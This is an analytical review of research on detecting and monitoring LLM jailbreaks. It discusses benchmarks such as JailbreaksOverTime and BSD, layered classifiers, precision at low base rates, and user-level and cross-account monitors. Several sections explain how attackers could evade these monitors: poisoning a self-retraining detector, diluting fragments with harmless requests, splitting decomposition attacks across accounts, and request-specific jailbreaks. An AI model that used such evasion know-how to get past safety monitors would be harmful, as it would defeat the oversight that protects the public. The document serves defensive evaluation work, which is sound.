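Hidden details are the least dependable of these obstacles to attackers. Anthropic has published the architecture, the training method and an example constitution, and has withheld only some details. Staff and contractors know more and could leak it, which is the risk Kerckhoffs described. Attackers can also practise on a system they build themselves. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time against layered filters that had held earlier attacks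 to 0%. It succeeded 33% of the time when they developed it without access to the target.

An evaluator can measure how much secrecy and bans hinder attackers without combining these effects into a single score. The red-teamers would get a full description of the defence and no bans, and the evaluator would record every query and every flag. The operator could then use the log to estimate roughly how many accounts the successful attacks would have needed under different ban rules, though attackers who feared a ban would behave more carefully. A second group of red-teamers with less information would show how much hiding the details helps the defence, as the two MELON tests did. If the evaluator reported only the result with secrecy and bans in place, the operator could not tell how much protection would remain if either failed.

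### When miss rates can be multiplied

Sharma and colleagues compare their layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. It is tempting to put a number on this by multiplying. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks whatever either one flags, then only 1% of attacks should get through. The exact rule is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

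The second factor equals B's ordinary miss rate only if the filters' misses are independent, meaning that B is as likely to miss an attack that A missed as one that A caught.

Attacks that are hard for one filter are often hard for another. Suppose that 90% of attacks are plain and 10% are well disguised, and that each filter misses 2% of the plain ones and 82% of the disguised ones. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both filters miss

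0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%

of attacks, nearly seven times the 1% that multiplication predicts. If attackers notice what works and send only disguised attacks, 67% get past both filters. An evaluator who has measured independence on a fixed set of prompts cannot assume that it will hold when attackers choose different ones.

Anthropic's filters could easily miss the same attacks, because the company trains them on data from the same rules. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different classifiers gave to about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. The linear probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with an external classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external ones. This is good evidence that different kinds of filter complement each other, but a lower correlation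 doesn't mean that they fail independently, and the comparison used a fixed set of exchanges.

Multiplying the two stages' miss rates does not suit the final system's design in any case, because the second, more compute-intensive classifier receives only what the probe sends to it. An attack that gets past the probe gets past the whole system, so the overall miss rate cannot be lower than the probe's, however good the second classifier is. Anthropic deals with this by having the probe escalate far more traffic than the system eventually refuses.

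Operating errors can also disable several layers at once. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. No estimate based on the classifiers' miss rates would have covered those exchanges.

Independence also matters for the harm that follows a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the value of their filters with a weapon-making process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. An attacker with an unrestricted model completes each step 95% of the time, and so completes the whole process 7.7% of the time. With the filters, the model gives full help on a step 60% of the time, and otherwise gives partial help that leads to success half the time. The chance of completing a step falls to 77%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all 50 is about 0.0002%, which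 the researchers describe as a reduction of five orders of magnitude.

They call the model illustrative and acknowledge that real steps are not independent. Assuming independence accounts for almost all of the reduction. If there were a 60% chance that one jailbreak gave full help on every step, and a 40% chance that it gave only partial help throughout, the attacker would complete the process 4.6% of the time, and the filters would have cut the risk by less than half. A universal jailbreak would make the steps succeed together in this way, which is a good reason to use the bounties to look for one.

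## JailbreaksOverTime: finding jailbreaks mixed into ordinary requests

Most requests to a public chatbot are harmless, and the jailbreaks among them change as people invent new ones. JailbreaksOverTime, a benchmark that Piet and colleagues released in April 2025, tests whether a filter can keep up with these changes without blocking harmless requests. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests dated from February to December 2023, so an evaluator can train a filter on the early months and test it on later ones.

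### The attacker in the benchmark

Piet and colleagues assume that the attacker is "unaware of the detector or does not adaptively craft a jailbreak" to get round it. The defender can retrain the detector at any time but does not know which incoming prompts are attacks. The chatbot's model stays fixed, because retraining a large model is slow and expensive.

The benchmark covers hand-written jailbreaks that fit into one message and work with many harmful requests. Piet and colleagues chose reusable jailbreaks because people can share them, whereas a jailbreak written for one request takes more effort per use. They left out computer-optimised jailbreaks, which they consider rare and resource-intensive.

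JailbreaksOverTime leaves out longer conversations mainly because single messages are simpler to study and more datasets of them exist. The paper adds that sending several messages takes the attacker more effort, but this is a weak reason to expect few such attacks. The red-teamers in Li and colleagues' study needed only about 14 minutes per success, and harm spread over several requests can be harder to notice.

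### Real dates and simulated attacks

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, the website where users voted on jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues collected 188 archived copies of the site and estimated each template's net votes, v, for every day. They then simulated ten attacks a day, half by novices and half by experienced users. Novices pick a template with probability proportional to v. Experienced users follow trends, so they pick in proportion to dv/dt, the rate at which a template is gaining votes.

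Another 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a collection from forums such as Reddit and Discord. Piet and colleagues relabelled it by hand because many of its "jailbreaks" were role-plays that worked for only one purpose. Most templates had an empty slot for the harmful request, so they put a different request in each.

The benign requests come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a set of ChatGPT conversations collected through a free public website with the users' consent. Piet and colleagues ran their sample through another model, checked the 1,200 prompts that produced toxic answers, and found 54 jailbreaks. They wanted to measure false positive rates (FPRs) as low as 0.1%, but these 54 prompts make up 0.27% of the sample. If the researchers had left them labelled as benign, a perfect detector would have appeared to have an FPR of 0.27%.

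The simulation makes the task easier by repeating templates. A typical JailbreakChat template appears about 40 times with different harmful requests, so a detector that has learned the template can catch all the later copies. Real attacks are more varied. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found more distinct tactics in real users' attacks than in three existing collections of jailbreak templates. Sampling by votes also gives little weight to obscure jailbreaks, some of which work very well. *Do Anything Now* (2023), the study behind JailbreakHub, tested 129 prompts from outside the main jailbreak communities, and 16 had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%.

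The jailbreaks and the benign requests also come from different sources, so a detector could score well partly by recognising each source's style. A separate score for the 54 jailbreaks found in WildChat would help check this, although the sample is small.

### A detector that nobody updates

Piet and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to detect jailbreak prompts before the chatbot answers them. They trained it on human-labelled data from the first month and then left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

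The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. The detector classified the week's prompts, and the researchers added all of them to the training data as if the labels were correct, then trained a new version on everything collected so far. Nobody labelled anything by hand after the first month. Averaged over the whole period, this cut the false negative rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which was as good as retraining with correct labels every week.

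The method worked less well when the detector started with less human-labelled data. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) in per cent.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining interval | FPR | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| One month | Weekly | 1% | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| One week | Weekly | 1% | 98.0 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
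| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5 | 95.6 | 99.8 |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5 | 95.5 | 99.6 |

A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose a detector recognises a jailbreak if it differs from a known one by at most r, and popular jailbreaks change by d each week. A fixed detector starts to fail after r/d weeks, while one retrained every T weeks fails only if Td is greater than r. With r = 6 and d = 1, the fixed detector starts to fail after six weeks, but monthly retraining works because jailbreaks change by only about four units between updates. If the operator waits two months, they change by more than eight, so the detector labels many of them as benign and then trains on those wrong labels.

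Self-labelling therefore depends on jailbreaks changing slowly. If they do, the detector still recognises most of this week's jailbreaks, so most of its new labels are correct, and training on those labels helps it recognise next week's.

Retraining the detector on its own labels can also make it worse, even without an attacker. With one week of initial labels and a false positive rate of 1%, the retrained detector did slightly worse than one that was never retrained. To save computation, Piet and colleagues tried retraining on only the half of the data about which the detector was least certain, which contains the prompts it is most likely to have labelled wrongly. Its true positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%.

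### What an attacker who knew about the retraining could do

The study did not test attacks on the retraining process, so its results cannot show how well the method would withstand them. The simplest attack would be to switch suddenly to a jailbreak unlike any in the training data. The detector may label it as benign, and the next round of retraining would then teach the detector to let similar prompts through. This could make the detector worse at catching jailbreaks, whereas a fixed detector would only become out of date.

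An attacker could also send harmless requests that share features with a planned jailbreak. The detector would correctly label these as benign and learn to associate the features with honest use. Checking the labels by hand would not reveal the problem, because the labels would be right. An attacker who wanted to cause disruption could instead put ordinary material into obvious attacks, so that the detector begins to flag honest users.

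The amount of traffic this would take is unknown. The benchmark has only about 550 prompts a week, far fewer than a busy chatbot would receive. But the attacker would need a large share only of the prompts that resemble the planned attack, and there may be few of those.

An evaluator could test this by giving red-teamers the retraining schedule and a weekly limit on prompts, then running the benchmark month by month with their prompts included. Comparing the results with those of a fixed detector under the same attack would show whether retraining had helped or harmed. The operator could also keep a fixed set of human-labelled prompts and reject any new version of the detector that does worse on it, although this would not protect against jailbreaks missing from the set.

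### Active monitoring

Piet and colleagues designed a second detector, called active monitoring, for jailbreaks that look nothing like earlier ones. It checks what a prompt can make a model do rather than how the prompt is worded. It runs only after a moderation filter flags the chatbot's answer as harmful. A language model then separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. The monitor replaces that request with each of ten other harmful requests, all for different kinds of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a test model.

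The monitor flags the original prompt as a jailbreak if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. It counts kinds of harm rather than harmful answers, which excludes prompts that produce the same story whatever request the monitor inserts.

At an FPR of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector caught 99.8% of all attempts at the same FPR. But on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the benchmark, the order reversed:

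| Attack | Prompts that produced harm | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 77% | 40% | 9% |
| GCG | 74% | 59% | 12% |

The last two columns count all attempts, including those that failed. The results are useful evidence that the monitor can detect unfamiliar attacks, but they come from only 32 AutoDAN and 24 GCG attack texts, each paired with 50 harmful requests, and neither kind was designed to evade the monitor. An attacker who knew how the monitor worked could write a jailbreak that works for only one request. The jailbreak would fail when the monitor replaced that request, so the monitor would miss it. Piet and colleagues report that the monitor did miss jailbreaks of this kind.

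Active monitoring also comes too late to block the first harmful answer, unless the operator holds the answer back while the extra tests run. Piet and colleagues suggest using it mainly to show analysts possible new attacks, which they could add to the other detector's training data. The analysts would also see some false alarms, like the one raised by a request to shorten a social media biography that mentioned shark wrestling.

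### How many flags are correct

An FPR of 0.1% sounds very low, but it can still mean that most flags are false alarms if attacks are rare. If π is the base rate, the share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call precision, is

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

In JailbreaksOverTime, 3,900 of the 23,550 requests are jailbreaks, so π is 16.6%. With a true positive rate of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag about 3,888 jailbreaks and 20 benign requests, so 99.5% of its flags would be correct.

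Now suppose, for illustration, that only 1 request in 10,000 is an attack. A million requests would contain 100 attacks. The detector would flag nearly all of them, along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign requests. Only 9% of the flags would be correct, even though the detector had not changed. The table shows how quickly precision falls.

| Base rate | Attacks flagged per million requests | Benign requests flagged per million | Precision |
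|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6% (the benchmark) | 165,108 | 834 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,970 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 997 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

A better TPR hardly changes this. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision is 8.7% with the fixed detector's TPR of 95.8% and 9.1% with the self-trained detector's 99.7%. Retraining is still worthwhile, because it cuts missed attacks from about four in a hundred to fewer than one. But for half the flags to be correct, the operator would need an FPR of about 0.01%. JailbreaksOverTime is too small to measure such a low rate reliably, since 0.01% of its benign requests is two prompts.

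Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what the system does with flagged requests. If it refuses them all, it refuses ten harmless requests for each attack it stops. That might be reasonable for questions about weapons but not for requests for rude jokes. If it only sends them to a more accurate classifier, as in Anthropic's two-stage system, 9% is very good. The probe in that system escalates 5.5% of all traffic, so at this base rate at least 99.8% of what it escalates would be harmless.

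Active monitoring's false positive rate of 1% would be a heavier burden for human analysts. In a million requests containing 100 attacks, they would receive about 10,000 false alarms and at most 96 real jailbreaks. The operator would have to sort the flagged requests further, perhaps by looking for the same template in many requests.

### Published estimates of the base rate

The base rate of jailbreaks depends on the chatbot, its users and what the researchers count as an attack. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks in WildChat, a rate of 0.27%, or about 1 in 365. The true rate on that website is probably higher, because they examined only prompts that had produced toxic answers from their test model. At 0.27%, about 73% of the self-trained detector's flags would be correct.

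Zhao and colleagues found 9,845 uses of seven well-known jailbreaks in the full WildChat collection, a count that excludes all other jailbreaks. That is 0.9% of conversations if each use was in a separate conversation, or 0.4% of messages if they counted individual messages. The uses were concentrated among a few people. The most common jailbreak appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. Many prompts were exact copies of text circulating online, which supports the view that copying is common.

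WildChat probably overstates the jailbreak rate on ordinary commercial chatbots. It offered free access without an account, and *JailbreakHunter* (2024) notes that people typically attempt more jailbreaks on anonymous public platforms than on commercial ones. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examined samples from places that attract jailbreakers, including two red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacking conference and a site for sharing striking chats. Even there, most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts.

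Attempts to obtain the most dangerous material are rarer still. A moderation tool classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages in WildChat as sexual. More recently, in December 2025, Anthropic's final classifier system flagged 0.05% of real Claude queries for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues did not report how many of those flags were correct, so the attacks that the system caught made up at most 1 query in 2,000, and perhaps far fewer.

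These sources suggest that a plausible rate for jailbreaks of all kinds on an open, anonymous site is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's figure is consistent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 for weapons-related attacks on a commercial chatbot, but also with 1 in 100,000. An operator would have to estimate the rate on their own service, for example by having people label a random sample of requests as well as the flagged ones.

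The rate can also change within hours. Someone running an automated search may send hundreds of thousands of attacks, most of them useless. During such a search, precision would rise because a larger share of the flags would be correct, even if the detector missed the one attack that worked.

### When half the test prompts are attacks

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made almost the opposite choices from Piet and colleagues. Their attacker has full access to the model and the detector and optimises the attack against both, but their test sets contain equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign prompts.

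A model processes a prompt in successive steps called layers, and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) uses the model's internal state at each one. The defender first stores the states for 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful ones. When a new prompt arrives, MTK ranks the 1,600 stored prompts at each layer by their distance from the new one and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts.

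A harmless prompt should have harmless neighbours at every layer. A jailbreak contains a harmful request but persuades the model to comply, so its neighbours tend to be harmful at some layers and harmless at others. Finally, an anomaly detector flags unusual sequences of ranks. It is trained only on harmless prompts, so MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks.

A balanced test set works well for measuring the TPR and the FPR because, unlike precision, they don't depend on the proportion of attacks. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' results for ordinary GCG attacks and adds the precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

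| FPR | TPR | Precision on the balanced test | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 99% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 74% | 99% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 93% | 94% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 0.1% |

At an FPR of 5%, which Zhang and colleagues use for most comparisons, a million requests would produce about 50,000 false alarms. At 0.1%, MTK has 99% precision but misses four attacks in five, so judging it by precision alone would be misleading. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they compared perform poorly at 0.1%.

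The choice of benign prompts matters as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. SelfDefend, a detector that uses a second language model, flagged 4% of ordinary benign prompts but 55% of these questions. Its overall FPR would be 4.5% if they made up 1% of benign traffic, and 9.1% if they made up 10%. MTK flagged only 2% of them, though a quarter of its stored harmless prompts came from the same benchmark. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) measures the FPR separately for several kinds of benign input, including random traffic and prompts likely to cause false alarms.

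### Attacks that succeed and escape detection

An attacker has to get past the detector and obtain a harmful answer with the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues report the probability of doing both as the "evasion attack success rate", which they calculate as

eASR = ASR × (1 − TPR).

With an ASR of 60% and a TPR of 90%, this gives 6%. Multiplying is correct if the detector is equally likely to miss successful and unsuccessful attacks. Otherwise the true figure can be as high as the smaller of ASR and 1 − TPR. For example, if 60 of 100 attacks succeed and 10 escape detection, the true figure is 10% if all ten that escape succeed, and zero if they all fail.

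The formula would also be exact if the TPR covered only successful attacks. But Zhang and colleagues report a TPR of 100% in several settings where the ASR was zero, so they must have included failed attacks.

In the main adaptive test on Llama 2, the ASR was 72% and the TPR 76%. The reported eASR is 17%, but the true value could be as high as 24%. In another setting, with an ASR of 38% and a TPR of 52%, the formula gives 18%, but the true value could be as high as 38%. The formula could also overestimate the true value, since changes that hide an attack may also weaken it. But an attacker with full access can run the detector on their own computer and keep only the prompts that both succeed and escape detection. Evaluators could avoid the problem by counting those prompts directly, since they already have both results for each prompt.

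In the adaptive test, MTK did much better than the four other detectors, which caught between 0 and 28% of the attacks aimed at them. It is less clear how strong the attacks on MTK were. Its list of ranks has no gradient for an attacker to follow, so Zhang and colleagues used three substitute objectives to try to make a jailbreak's internal states resemble those of harmless prompts. Athalye and colleagues had found that image defences without a usable gradient often failed once the attacker found a better approximation. A search that needs no gradient, like the one Nasr and colleagues used, would be a valuable further test.

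Zhang and colleagues tried each objective with nine balances between jailbreaking the model and avoiding detection, making 27 settings. MTK's average TPR was 85%. In six settings the TPR was 100%, but no attack succeeded, so these settings are not evidence of a strong detector. Without them the average is 81%. To compare MTK with other detectors, the researchers used the balance with the highest ASR, though an attacker would want the one with the most undetected successes.

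A real attacker could also try every setting on the same harmful request. The highest eASR for any one setting was 19%. If the 27 results were independent and the formula were right, at least one setting would work on about 90% of requests. The results are probably not independent, because some requests are easier than others, so the figure could be much closer to 19%. Recording which requests each setting worked on would give the actual figure without any new attacks.

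## Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses: harm spread over harmless-looking requests

The detectors in JailbreaksOverTime mostly judge one prompt at a time, so they are poorly suited to detecting decomposition attacks, in which no single request need look harmful. The audit of six defences tried such attacks within single conversations, but an attacker can also send the requests in separate conversations and combine the answers. A stateful defence judges a user's history of requests rather than each request alone. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) present Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), which measures how much decomposition attacks help an attacker and how well a defender can detect them. They released it in June and have revised it since.

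Such attacks also happen outside research. Brown and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign in which the attackers split their intrusions into many requests that each looked plausible. Anthropic responded partly by finding and banning the accounts involved.

### Measuring what the attacker gains

The attacker in BSD uses a weak model without safeguards, such as an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model breaks the harmful question into several narrower ones, the strong model answers them, and the weak model uses those answers to answer the original question. The attacker does not need to know which filters guard the strong model.

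The attack success rate (ASR) alone would include answers that the attacker could have got without the strong model. Brown and colleagues therefore calculate

misuse uplift = r(attack) − r(weak),

where r(attack) is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r(weak) is the share the weak model completes when asked directly. If the weak model gets 25% of the answers right and the attack gets 50%, the uplift is 25 percentage points.

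Existing question sets were unsuitable for measuring harm spread over harmless-looking requests. Weak models could already do many of the tasks in jailbreak benchmarks, and strong models often did not refuse questions about dangerous knowledge. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered, rather than refused, more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

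The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 on which three strong models agreed about the answer, and of those, the 1,227 that Claude refused. Finally, they kept the questions that the weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions. The same process produced a separate set of 15 cybersecurity questions. An appendix lists 7,500 biology candidates over three rounds instead of 4,800, but the final number is the same.

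The researchers used agreement between models in place of known correct answers. The difficulty filter makes this riskier. If the three strong models agreed on a wrong answer, a weak model that chose another option would appear to have failed, so questions with wrong answer keys are more likely than others to pass the last filter.

### How well the attacks worked

For each model, the table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly with the best of four jailbreaks and with the better of two decomposition attacks.

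| Strong model | Direct request | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 |

Decomposition had by far its largest advantage on GPT-5. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one jailbreak beat decomposition by 1.7 points, which is within the reported margins of error. Any attack had less to gain on models that already answered most questions when asked directly.

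Each attack could call the strong model at most 12 times per question, and the researchers scaled back some of the jailbreaks to fit this limit. The table therefore does not show what a persistent attacker could achieve.

The better decomposition attack on GPT-5 used a weak model that the researchers had trained to split up questions. They trained it on 700 examples that o3-mini had written from harmless exam questions, so the company running o3-mini would have had little reason to object to the requests. The training raised the score on GPT-5 from 45.3% to 50.6%.

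Splitting a question could also raise the score by making the models do more work on it. To check this, the researchers ran the attack on ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model would answer directly. Splitting these questions lowered the score, so the gain on BSD comes from getting round refusals.

However, many of the narrower questions did not look harmless, and GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them. Several refusals on related subjects give the operator some evidence about a user, even if none of the answered requests would attract attention.

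### Why the gap on GPT-5 is partly an effect of scoring

The best jailbreak on GPT-5 scored 18.7%. The published examples have four options, so guessing every answer would score about 25%. The jailbreak scored lower than that because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. In a decomposition attack, the weak model gives the final answer, so it can guess even if the strong model has refused every request.

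An attacker whose jailbreak fails can also guess the answer. If all of the jailbreak's failures on GPT-5 were refusals, guessing on those questions would raise its score from 18.7% to about 39%. Decomposition's advantage would then shrink from 32 points to about 12.

The researchers also ran the decomposition procedure with the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, answering its own narrower questions, and it scored between 28% and 33%. GPT-5's help added about 17 to 23 points to that score, which is still substantial.

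The uplift depends heavily on the weak model. Qwen2.5-7B is small, and the researchers had chosen the questions partly because it got them wrong. They later tried larger open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5, so its uplift was zero. An attacker who could run Qwen3-235B would have done better with it alone than with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 together.

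Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, but it started at only 34% because it refused some questions. An attacker could remove those refusals with a little training, so GPT-5 probably adds less than 37 points. The larger models used only six sub-questions and no special training, so a better attack might have raised all of these figures.

The uplift was smaller in cybersecurity, partly because the strong models refused fewer of those questions when asked directly. With only 15 questions, each one moves the score by almost seven points.

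### Detecting single requests

To test detection, Brown and colleagues split both BSD and WMDP questions into smaller requests, then labelled those from BSD as attacks and those from WMDP as benign. Both kinds of request concern the same sciences, so telling them apart is harder than telling attack fragments from requests for recipes or holiday plans.

The researchers scored each detector by AUC, the probability that it gives a random attack request a higher score than a random benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on decomposition attacks. They then trained it on a fifth of the prompts, which raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. A real defender would rarely have examples from the attacker's own program, so the higher scores overstate how well the detector would do in practice.

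### Judging a history instead

Stateful detection was first used for other kinds of classifier. An attacker who cannot see inside an image classifier often looks for an adversarial example by sending many almost identical images and watching how the output changes. In 2020, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed detecting this by comparing each new image with a window of earlier ones. Blacklight, a 2022 system, made the comparison faster by storing compact fingerprints of the images. In 2023, Feng and colleagues published an adaptive attack on such defences, which they described in the paper's title as "not yet secure".

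A similar problem arose earlier in malware detection. Some detectors monitor the sequence of operations that a running program requests from the operating system. In 2002, Wagner and Soto described mimicry attacks, in which malicious code imitates a normal sequence, for example by adding operations that have no effect.

Fragments of a decomposition attack are harder to connect than near-copies of an image. A question about wiring and a question about insurance may have no words in common. Brown and colleagues therefore looked for suspicious requests from the same user rather than requests that resemble each other.

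The simplest monitor reads only a user's most recent requests. An attacker who knows this can send harmless requests between the fragments until the monitor no longer sees the earlier fragments. The improved monitor scores every request, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious from the user's whole history, and gives them to a language model to judge together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single requests to 0.86 when judging users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

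The researchers then varied the share of an attacker's requests that were fragments. The table gives the precision when the detector caught 90% of the attacks.

| Fragments among the attacker's requests | Precision, single requests | Precision, users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

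From 81% to 87% of the flags on users were false alarms. The paper labels these figures "FPR", which normally means the share of benign users who were flagged, but each is exactly 100% minus the precision.

Brown and colleagues conclude that the user-level monitor does dramatically better because its precision holds up as fragments become rarer. But one column measures precision over single requests, which has to fall as fragments make up less of the traffic, while the other measures precision over users, which depends on the share of users who are attackers. That share need not change as fragments become rarer, and the paper does not state it.

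The last row suggests that the monitor may have done little better than chance. The simulated histories contained 10 to 400 requests. If only 1 in 4,000 of an attacker's requests is a fragment, even a history of 400 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. To catch 90% of such attackers, a monitor would have to flag about nine in ten of all users, and its precision would be close to the share of attackers in the simulation. That share would then be about 17%, so the 18.7% precision in the first row would be hardly better than chance. This argument does not apply if the researchers used longer histories for this table. Reporting the share of attackers would show whether the monitor beat chance.

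### How dilution hides an attack

A simple calculation shows why mixing in harmless requests works so well. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of benign requests and 25% of attack fragments, and the operator counts each user's flags. After n requests, a benign user has 0.05n flags on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 × n). If a fraction f of an attacker's requests are fragments, the attacker has 0.20fn more flags than that on average. For the attacker's expected count to stand three standard deviations above the benign average,

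0.20fn ≥ 3√(0.0475n), so n ≥ 10.7 / f².

| Share of requests that are fragments | Requests needed | Fragments sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 43 | 21 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1,070 | 107 |
| 1 in 100 | about 107,000 | about 1,070 |

If fragments are five times rarer, the monitor needs 25 times as many requests to detect the attacker, who gets five times as many fragments answered before then. The attacks in BSD needed at most 12 fragments. By the formula, an attacker with 12 fragments falls below the detection threshold after only two harmless requests.

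The calculation is approximate because it assumes that requests are independent, that every benign user has the same flag rate, and that the counts follow a normal curve. With 43 requests, the counts are small enough that about 1 benign user in 200 would cross the threshold, rather than the 1 in 740 that the normal curve predicts. Even at the stated number of requests, the attacker's count will fall below the threshold about half the time.

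Differences between honest users are a bigger problem. An attacker who sends one fragment in every ten requests has an overall flag rate of 7%. A toxicologist or a security engineer might have the same rate in ordinary work, and a longer history would not distinguish them from the attacker. The operator also has to allow for how few users are attackers, as with the base rates in JailbreaksOverTime.

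Keeping only the most suspicious requests helps, but benign requests can still take up places on the list. If 5% of harmless requests are flagged, 4,000 of them would produce about 200 flags. The three or so flagged fragments from a 12-part attack would have to rank above most of those to make a list of 30.

Another approach records what a user has obtained instead of averaging suspicion. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, had experts list the components of each harmful task. A language model reads the assistant's answers in each session and marks which components the answers supplied. The monitor adds these to a permanent inventory for the user and raises an alarm when the inventory contains enough components of any one task. In principle, harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory and cannot dilute it.

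In 336 test cases, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0% with about the same precision. A detector that kept the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions. When Isak and Dressman added benign sessions, all the detectors still performed fairly well, which contradicts their introduction, where they report that such sessions weakened the 20-message detector. Flooding the history with copies of one suspicious session reduced detection more. With 25 copies, the 20-message detector's true positive rate (TPR) fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

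Magnet can find only tasks that an expert has already broken down into components, and the evaluation covered only two such tasks. An attacker who reaches the same result another way may obtain components that are not on the expert's list.

### Attackers with several accounts

All these user-level tests assume the attacker uses one account. Someone who sends 12 fragments from 12 accounts leaves only one fragment in each account's history. Google Threat Intelligence Group's reports of bulk account registration suggest that some attackers can already do this.

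In a follow-up study, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) searched for related requests across accounts. Their monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups it with others on similar subjects. If a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together. About 99% of traffic never reaches this slower step, so most users notice almost no delay.

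The researchers tested the monitor with an attack in which an open-weight model supervised copies of GPT-5.2, each of which received only a narrow task. The open-weight model solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises alone, but 37% to 40% with the copies' help. The researchers hid the attacks among benign conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's harmful requests.

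| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | TPR | False positive rate (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts helped in both cases. However, both monitors did worse at 100 to 1, and attacks on a large public service could be much rarer than that. A false positive rate of 1.47% also means that about 1 in 68 benign conversations includes a refusal.

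Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months. They knew its full design, could see its scores and groupings, and could reset its memory. Renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter related fragments among different groups, so Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to search several nearby groups at once. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers reused variations of the same attack in different sessions. Trial and error makes an adaptive attacker stronger, but it can also give a stateful defence more evidence of the attack.

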